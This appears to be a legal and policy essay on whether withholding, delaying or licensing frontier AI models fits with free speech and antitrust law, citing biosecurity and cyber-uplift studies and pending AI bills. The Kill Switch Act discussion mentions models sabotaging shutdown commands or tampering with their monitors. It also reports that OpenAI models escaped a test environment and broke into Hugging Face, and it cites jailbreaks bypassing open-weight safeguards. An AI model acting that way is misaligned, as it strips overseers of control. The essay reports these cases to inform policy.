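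The suit has an obvious weakness. Several executives said publicly that they favored a slowdown, and those statements are protected speech. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

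If the labs did make a binding agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. The 1945 Associated Press case is less similar, because the AP kept news from rival papers to protect its members' businesses, whereas a slowdown would mostly limit the labs' own products. But a joint decision to withhold could affect readers and researchers more severely, since they would have no comparable model to turn to.

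Some forms of cooperation don't carry this risk. Labs can warn each other about a new way around their safeguards and still decide for themselves what to release. They would lose that freedom if they agreed on a launch date or a list of forbidden subjects.

Amodei recognized the antitrust problem in his essay and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks among the labs "or at least" enabled them. Enabling the talks, for instance by promising not to sue, would probably leave the decision private. If officials helped decide which models the labs would withhold, a user could argue that the government and the companies had acted jointly, and *Halleck* would no longer protect the arrangement from the First Amendment.

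## How much safety does withholding buy, and what does it cost?

Every test a court might apply to a withheld model depends partly on how dangerous the model is and whether withholding it would prevent the harm. Since mid-2025, researchers have learned much more about both. They have tested novices in a laboratory with and without AI, and government testers have let models attack simulated company networks.

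### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the danger that a model's release adds beyond the danger from existing tools. A chatbot that explains how a lock works adds almost no risk if the local library has a book with the same explanation.

The AI company Reflection applied this idea to its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using only one model. The trial compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that people could already use. Outside experts helped write the scoring system, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial could not show whether any would have worked.

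Kimi K3 is a better comparison than a search engine, because people would still have Kimi K3 if Reflection withheld Beam. A court would need the same comparison, since a restriction prevents only the harm that the model would have added. But a regulator that made only this comparison could approve ten models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without finding one worth stopping. Also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2024, would help.

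### What the biology trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus.

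Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI making people anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and it got further through almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

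People gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and they beat experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, found that the best agents match or exceed human experts without a novice involved.

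These findings are consistent with each other if hands-on skill is the main obstacle. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Answering those questions doesn't require the hands-on skill needed to keep cells alive for a week.

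A government lawyer could fairly object that the laboratory trial is out of date. The models it used were more than a year old by late 2026, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. The trial also tested only novices, whereas a trained scientist from a neighboring field already has the manual skills and may need only the knowledge a model provides. Still, the best physical evidence so far shows at most a modest benefit to users, and a government relying on the computer-based results would be assuming that they carry over to the laboratory.

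### What the hacking tests found

The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. The two best models completed the whole attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it once.

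In another test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into attacks. The best models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder take over the target. Kimi K3 did this with none of them.

The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the results show what those models can do, and a member of the public would have got less help. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route the designers had put there deliberately. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

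Marginal risk is harder to judge from such tests because they compare models with each other and mostly leave out what a skilled person can do without one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, even without a model like Mythos, researchers can already find many of the flaws it finds. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. A model that also builds the attack could help a criminal who lacks that skill a lot, even if it adds little for an expert.

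### Why weights differ from hosted access

A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights, and people who have the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, points out that a company that publishes weights also loses the chance to watch for misuse and to improve its safeguards when somebody gets around them.

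Some developers release open-weight models with weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its successor's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but their finding agrees with the other results.

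Weights should be treated more strictly than hosted access because their release is permanent. A government that wrongly allows hosted access can still restrict it when new evidence appears, but it cannot undo the publication of weights.

Publishing weights adds danger only until somebody else publishes equally capable ones. If a rival will do so in three months, an early release brings the danger forward by three months. That could still be disastrous, but it is much shorter than "forever", the word the Fifth Circuit used about gun files. The argument that release is irreversible is strongest for weights far more capable than any people can already download, and very weak for a model less capable than Kimi K3.

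Permanence also benefits lawful users. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or retire them. A user who had downloaded a model before June 12 would not have lost it that evening.

### How long withholding can work

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a rough measure of how long withholding can keep an ability from spreading. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, made the most recent estimate for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their hacking index, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

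AISI put the gap at four to seven months when it tested GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a gap of about four months, since it describes the model, released in June, as comparable in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

The gap in overall ability between open-weight and closed models is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, had found an average gap of four months for the first part of the year.

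These figures differ partly because they count different things. Raschka's figure of 93 days grows by one each day until a better open-weight model appears, and the gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are.

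All these estimates also start from the day a closed model reached the public. Raschka notes that labs may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the real lead longer. Withholding might lengthen it further, because a rival can't train its own model on the answers of a model it can't use.

Even after a model's weights are published, its abilities spread in stages, because the largest models need expensive computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A commentary in Lawfare anticipates a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That may be true over several years, but a six-month delay could still help. The commentary recommends that governments concentrate on better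 defenses, which take time to build.

### A 90-day delay

Suppose a lab finishes a model that can break into systems that no downloadable model can. The government orders the lab to keep it from the public for 90 days, but lets companies that maintain important software use it. The delay protects people until it ends or until somebody publishes an equally capable model without working safeguards, whichever comes first.

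| When an equal open-weight model appears | Basis for the figure | Days of protection | Days of waiting after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Hypothetical surprise release | 30 | 60 |
| Day 64 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall lag when its weights came out | 64 | 26 |
| Day 180 to 210 | Lee and Barry's estimate for hacking | 90 | 0 |

Since the model's main danger is hacking, the last row is probably the best guess. On that estimate, a 90-day delay would protect people throughout. But during the last five or six months of a one-year delay, lawful users would go without the model while attackers could download something just as good.

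What happens on day 91 depends on how the lab releases the model. If it publishes the weights, attackers get the full model at once. If it offers hosted access with good safeguards, most attackers have to wait for the open-weight copy, so the government might get much of the benefit without delaying the release at all.

The delay also does little good unless defenders use it. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them, or about 6 percent. At that rate, defenders who found 1,000 flaws during the delay would have repaired about 60, leaving 940 for attackers to find. If they repaired 600, the same delay would do ten times as much good. The share may have risen after May as maintainers had more time, but more people to write repairs would have helped more than a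 longer delay.

A repair protects users only after they install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A burst of repairs during the 90 days could therefore help attackers who already have an open-weight model, unless the updates reach users quickly. Basing the length of a delay on the time users need to install updates would make more sense than picking a round number.

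Z.ai itself tried a much shorter delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. It then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two weeks may have let the partners repair a few urgent flaws, but judging by the tests Fasano and colleagues ran in September, the delay did not produce safeguards that could withstand a determined user.

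Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the best real example of a longer delay. Fasano and colleagues say it let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But Krikorian's figures show that the number of flaws repaired can be far smaller than the number found.

### What withholding costs

The best-documented harm from withholding is to defenders. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, reports that Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, all in a single release. His evidence covers only one team's gain from access, and he gives no count of the flaws that went unrepaired elsewhere because of the June shutdown.

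He also objects that the shutdown did little to stop attackers, because other models already had similar abilities, and that defenders badly needed Anthropic's models. These arguments weaken each other, because if attackers had a good substitute, defenders could presumably have used it too. He could plausibly answer that defenders had built their work around one model and would lose time by switching, but the harm would then be days or weeks of disruption, and nobody has measured it.

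Krikorian's broader claim that openness has consistently favored defenders is also an assertion. He argues that defenders are more numerous and better coordinated. Work by Ament and colleagues suggests the opposite in at least one situation, because an attacker needs to exploit a published fix only once, while defenders have to get the update to everyone.

AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires a model's weights, but it did not estimate how much research would stop if companies published fewer of them. It also measured prices, which matter to a university with a small budget. A long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Attackers also benefit from the lower prices, so the figures support arguments both for and against withholding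 weights.

The June order explicitly shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, but no public data show how much work this stopped. Nor do any support Legion LegalTech's claim that it could never catch up. Krikorian writes that millions of people relied on the models but gives no source for the number.

The loss to lawful speakers also depends on the alternatives they had. People who used Fable 5 to write or study still had Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. That difference may have been slight for a student summarizing an article, but someone working on a problem that only the best model could handle may have had no useful substitute.

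Withholding shifts power, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Krikorian objects that officials can now turn off a widely used model in an evening without publishing a reason. Withholding also gives an advantage to the companies and agencies that keep access. If the best downloadable model is six months behind on hacking, a company on the approved list can test its products with tools that a small competitor won't have for half a year. The gap that makes a delay useful for safety also makes exclusion more harmful. That is a reason to put maintainers of widely used free software on the list, as well as large technology firms.

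### What would show immediate and irreparable harm

The evidence on AI hacking would probably be enough to show a real danger under intermediate scrutiny. Government institutes in two countries have measured models' hacking ability, and other researchers have shown a cheap, practical use for it. To justify a particular delay, the government would still have to show that no available model could do the same damage and that defenders were using the time.

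The Pentagon Papers test, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm, would be much harder to meet. The biology trials fall far short of it. A trial in which people with an unreleased model succeeded in the laboratory far more often than people with the best downloadable one would be better evidence. An epidemic would certainly cause irreparable harm, but even with that evidence, a court could doubt that the harm was immediate, because someone would still have to obtain the materials, do the work and decide to use the result.

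Suppose testers showed that a new model could take over the computers of working hospitals with their usual defenses running, and that no available model could do this. Suppose the hospitals needed three weeks to install a repair. If the lab published the weights tomorrow, an attack could begin within hours and patients could die. This case is about as close to publishing a troop ship's sailing date as an AI model is likely to get, and it would support an order blocking release for three weeks.

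No public test has shown anything like this. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the government and Anthropic never agreed on whether the evidence about Fable 5 showed a serious danger. Even the hospital evidence would justify only a weaker restriction on a hosted model, because the provider could disconnect the model's tools, block the relevant requests and watch for attempts while the hospitals installed the repair.

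## Can a model licensing law be written to respect free speech?

A three-week block on a model that could shut down hospitals would need a law that specifies who may order it, on what evidence, and how soon a judge reviews it. Mark and Scher think only Congress can provide such a law. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance, and no existing statute clearly lets an agency license AI models.

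### Safeguards before the courts decide

Vagle proposes that any law licensing weights should include First Amendment protections now, even though courts may later decide that weights are not speech. The best reason is that leaving out necessary protections would be much worse than including unnecessary ones. If Congress includes deadlines and court review and the Supreme Court then holds that weights are not speech, the agency will have spent some time on hearings the First Amendment didn't require. If Congress leaves them out and the Court holds that weights are speech, a judge could strike down the whole licensing system years after it began, and dangerous models might then be released without review.

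The safeguards would also protect people whose free speech claims don't depend on model weights. A license for hosted access affects people who read the model's output, and an official who dislikes a company's politics can abuse any license, even a liquor license.

Legal writers disagree about how likely a licensing law is to survive a First Amendment challenge. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a bill preventing the creation and distribution of models with hazardous capabilities would be upheld, usually under intermediate scrutiny. The law may not survive without safeguards if Thorlin is right, and including them would be little burden to the agency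 even if the Lawfare article is right and the agency would win without them.

### Five proposals compared

The American proposals differ most in how early a judge gets involved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing the frontier. In October, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the bill's main terms.

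Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed in September with a bill to ban superintelligence. The European Commission already has similar powers under the European Union's AI Act.

| | Amodei's outline | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | EU AI Act |
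|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government | A court, at the government's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress for the ban, a new agency for other advanced models | The European Commission |
| Standard | Training that is too risky | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | Matching or exceeding people across many tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | "Necessary and appropriate" |
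| Time limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | No block until a judge agrees | None on the order, five days to answer an appeal | None on the ban; the pause lasts until the agency has rules | No fixed limit |
| Who must prove what | For Congress to settle | The government proves the risk | The Secretary finds an incident, then the company must get the order undone | Developers would probably have to pass the agency's review | The Commission has to justify its decision |
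| Access to a judge | For Congress to settle | Before the block | After the block, in the D.C. Circuit | Ordinary lawsuits, unless Congress limits them | After the decision, in the EU's courts |
| Public reasons | For Congress to settle | Court rulings are normally public | Report to Congress, and notice of the order to users | The ban is public; the agency's rules would govern the rest | The company gets reasons, but secrets stay confidential |

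Amodei calls his text an "early outline", so Congress would still have to write most of its procedures.

### Shutting a model down after an incident

The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop such a system, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as saying that no advanced model should be deployed without a reliable off switch. Requiring companies to have the switch hardly affects speech by itself, but the speech problem begins when the government uses it.

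A licensing official has to predict harm, but the Secretary could issue an order under the bill only after a covered incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command, or unintended conduct that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The government could compare the shutdown to closing the bookstore in *Arcara*, because it would be responding to what the model did rather than what it wrote. The bill also requires a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would help the government under intermediate scrutiny.

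But the definition of an incident covers much more than deaths and sabotage, because it includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that kept praising one presidential candidate against its developer's instructions would arguably qualify, even if it hurt nobody. Congress could avoid this by limiting the definition to the bill's own examples, such as a model tampering with the system that monitors it.

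Another provision would let the Secretary, after an incident, order a company to suspend a user whom the Secretary considers a risk for violating the company's terms of service. Those terms can forbid lawful writing, such as sexual fiction. The First Amendment does not restrict a company's own rules, but under this provision the government would be enforcing them. A judge might find such an order disproportionate to the incident, but deleting the power would be simpler.

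The procedure is quick but weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a denial. The company can therefore go to the D.C. Circuit within about a week, whereas *Freedman* would have required the government to go to a judge.

The company could not safely keep its model running while it waited for the court, because violating an order carries penalties of up to $20 million a day, or up to $600 million over 30 days. Oddly, the bill guarantees the company a hearing before the government fines it but not before the government shuts down its model.

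The bill gives only the company a right to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, so users would need another way to challenge an order in court. This could greatly affect the outcome, because a court that considers only the company's lost revenue may give little weight to users' loss of a source of answers. When the same court refused in April to suspend the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic, it wrote that the company's interests "seem primarily financial in nature", according to the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. The bill would be much more likely to survive a free speech challenge if it let users join the case and made an order expire after seven days unless a judge extended it.

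CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the required switch would give attackers a weakness to exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The article also correctly objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger, but using them has a legal advantage, because a company can tell whether the law applies to it and an official can't reinterpret a numerical threshold to target a critic.

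The same article argues that the bill would not cover the incidents that inspired it, because it exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, recounts that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The exemption may be narrower than the critic thinks. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that is breaking into another company is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied.

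### A ban, and three versions of Anthropic's standard

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

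The bill's generality would help in court, because Congress would set one rule for every developer and no official could use it to favor one lab over another. The second definition also concerns a danger that has little to do with any message. The first definition would be much harder to defend, because current models do better than most people at many kinds of mental work. Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. Courts strike down laws so vague that people can't tell what they forbid, and are stricter about this when speech is at stake. A developer who couldn't tell whether a writing assistant was lawful might well not offer it.

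The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator, which MeriTalk reports would be a cabinet-level agency, had rules and a review process. If a president never appointed anyone to run the agency, the pause could continue indefinitely, and no developer could end it by showing that a model was safe. Mark and Scher warned that a moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint. A moratorium with no end date would come even closer. A pause that expired after six months unless Congress renewed it would be easier to justify.

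Anthropic has supported three different arrangements within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the company's June plan to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. (Under a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, the outside evaluator could not block anything.) The draft bill that leaked in October would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's November outline would let the government block risky training.

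Of the three, the October draft protects free speech best. The government must go to court first, carry the burden of proof, and show a danger fairly close to the one in Justice Stewart's test. A model with alarming but unproven abilities would probably be allowed, which helps explain why safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also work only if the government knew about a release in advance, since winning in court after someone had posted the weights would be pointless.

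Amodei's outline is somewhat easier to defend legally because its restrictions would apply earlier. When the government stops a training run, no one loses access to a finished model's answers, so the restriction is further from speech than a ban on release. He also proposes a waiting period before a lab can use a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would leave officials little discretion if Congress fixed the number of days. The wait would restrict the lab's researchers, who read a model's answers as well as use them, but only for one purpose and for a short time.

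The evaluators raise a more delicate problem. Amodei wants them to have much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun to provide it. If a law required this access and officials chose the evaluators, the evaluators could see drafts of the document that sets out the values a model should hold. This would be similar to placing a government inspector in a newsroom, which few people would accept. A law could reduce the problem by having independent organizations do the evaluations and limiting them to testing for dangerous abilities.

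The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers do not need permission to launch a model. The Commission must explain its decision to the company, which can sue, but a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision.

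European human-rights law permits more prior restraints than American law does, but requires careful scrutiny of them. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order that kept newspapers from printing a former spy's allegations, but only until his book came out in the United States, after which the order protected very little. The Commission would face the same difficulty if it kept a model off the market while Europeans could download one just as capable.

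### Making labs publish instead of asking permission

Disclosure laws let a developer release its model when it likes, provided it gives the public or the government certain information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

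Several federal proposals follow the same approach. Lieu's office describes the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as a national standard for risk-management frameworks, auditing and incident reports. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and other incidents.

These laws avoid prior restraint but compel speech, which the First Amendment also limits. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. A requirement to report that a model broke into a company's computer systems should easily pass a similar test.

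A safety framework is harder to classify, because a company has to say which risks it considers serious and what it will do about them. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies form opinions about speech and act as censors. Reporting on whether a model can hack into a bank has much less to do with anyone's speech, but a law that required reports on whether a model's answers spread dangerous ideas would be at serious risk of being struck down.

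xAI's pending challenge to California's training-data law may clarify some of this. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March, but he cautioned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI, a legal research group. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which could decide how closely courts should review AI disclosure rules in general.

A law can also inform the public without making the company supply every opinion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that an independent evaluator publish a review of each frontier developer's tests and risk reports. The developer would have to cooperate and pay, but the conclusions would be the evaluator's. This works only if competent evaluators exist. In its comments on OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what the plan needed, including the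 institutions to do the assessing, had yet to be built.

Disclosure requirements are also hard for some developers to meet. Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety proposals often assume a single company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens later. A university that posts a model's weights, for example, can't report incidents it never hears about. In recent California debates, open-source developers got lawmakers to change the bills by explaining such problems, but this took technical and legal expertise that many such groups lack. A reporting duty limited to incidents the developer knows about would avoid punishing people merely for publishing.

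### Liability, identity checks and computing limits

Liability law lets a developer decide whether to release a model, then makes the developer pay for harm the model causes. Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed a safety statute. Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. That seems right, because the losses from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, and money can't undo deaths.

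Liability for the harm a model causes raises the same speech problem as *Smith v. California*, in which fear of liability would have led booksellers to carry fewer books. Courts have protected publishers from some of this liability. Two readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* picked and ate species they thought were safe, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1991 that they could not recover from the publisher, partly because such liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. If courts held a developer liable for every bad answer its model gave, the developer would have a strong reason to stop the model from answering medical questions. Liability for failing to test a model for a known danger, such as breaking into networks, would discourage much less speech.

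With identity checks, most people can use a model freely and must prove who they are only for risky work, but those who do that work lose their anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and it struck down the postcard rule in *Lamont* because the rule made readers identify themselves to the government as people who wanted communist mail. A graduate student might likewise hesitate to ask a model about a virus if her name went into a federal file.

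The 2025 decision allowing age checks on pornography sites suggests that courts will accept some verification. A check would be easier to defend if a private verifier confirmed that the student belonged to a laboratory and never sent her questions to the government. But identity checks do little to restrict access to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Limits on computing power are the furthest from speech. Mark and Scher say that hardware falls outside the First Amendment, and a cap on very large training runs could apply equally to chatbots and to models that predict the weather. But the materials people need to speak have some protection, which is why Minnesota's tax on newspapers' paper and ink failed. A cap only on models that discuss politics would probably fail for the same reason.

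Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since running a large model takes many of them. But a limit on computing power gets weaker whenever someone finds a way to train the same model with less of it. The government would then be tempted to keep the new method secret, so a rule chosen because it didn't restrict speech could lead to the suppression of research papers.

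### Are courts too slow or too lenient?

Safety advocates have good reason to worry about court deadlines, because an agency might need months to learn what a new model can do, and a mistaken release of weights can't be undone. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Adding court review seems unlikely to speed it up.

Courts can move very fast, though, when a case demands it. The government sued *The New York Times* over the Pentagon Papers on June 15, 1971, and got a temporary order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled 15 days later, on June 30. Fable 5, by comparison, spent 18 days offline without any judge reviewing the order. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish" in the Pentagon Papers case, and a dispute about a model's hidden abilities could be harder to understand than one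 about old documents. Still, a judge can order a short hold on weights in a day, then take a few weeks to hear from experts with the dangerous details under seal.

Quick decisions won't satisfy advocates who object to the burden of proof, which allows a model's release when its tests are inconclusive. Congress can reduce, though not remove, the risk of releasing a dangerous model this way by requiring developers to run specified tests and hand over the results. For content-neutral limits, it can also ask judges to require less than the near certainty needed under the Pentagon Papers test. Advocates who consider any real chance of catastrophe unacceptable will find even this too lenient. A court that fully accepted their position would have to let the government block almost any powerful model, because nobody can prove that such a model is safe.

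An American license would also miss many of the models that raise concern. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A license on American releases would not stop Chinese developers from posting weights. To close that gap, Congress might have to forbid Americans to download Chinese models, and such a ban would invite comparison with *Lamont*. The government would have a stronger reason than it had in that case for holding up the *Peking Review*, but enforcing the ban could mean watching what people download.

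### Would the executive follow the rules?

Civil libertarians are also concerned that officials can restrict models without a licensing law, and recent events support this concern. Trump's June 2 order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later a Commerce Department letter took two models offline. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that rejecting preclearance means nothing if officials can restrict any model after its launch. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, writes that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

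Even a careful licensing law could make matters worse if it left the government's older powers in place. Officials who disliked its deadlines could send another export letter or phone the lab instead. The law should therefore say that it is the only way for any agency to keep Americans from a model. Congress tried this with wiretapping in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance. The Bush administration bypassed that law after the September 11 attacks, and the public found out only in 2005, when *The New York Times* published a story it had delayed. Such a clause gives people an argument in court only if they learn that the government has violated it.

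That makes public disclosure as important as any deadline. The current review framework is still secret, and MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. The Kill Switch Act would partly improve on this by requiring the company to tell users about an order and the Secretary to report to Congress. But it would also exempt from public-records laws any nonpublic information that companies submit, which could hide the evidence behind an order as well as trade secrets. Congress could instead require the government to publish every order within a few days, removing only the dangerous technical details, and to log every informal request that a lab delay or limit a model.

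No wording can prevent an administration from keeping a poor log or ignoring the law. But a lab that refused an unlogged request could point to the statute, and a judge would have an easier case than the one Legion LegalTech brought in June. Congress would also have to make sure someone other than the lab could sue, because labs that depend on the government's goodwill have often preferred to negotiate.
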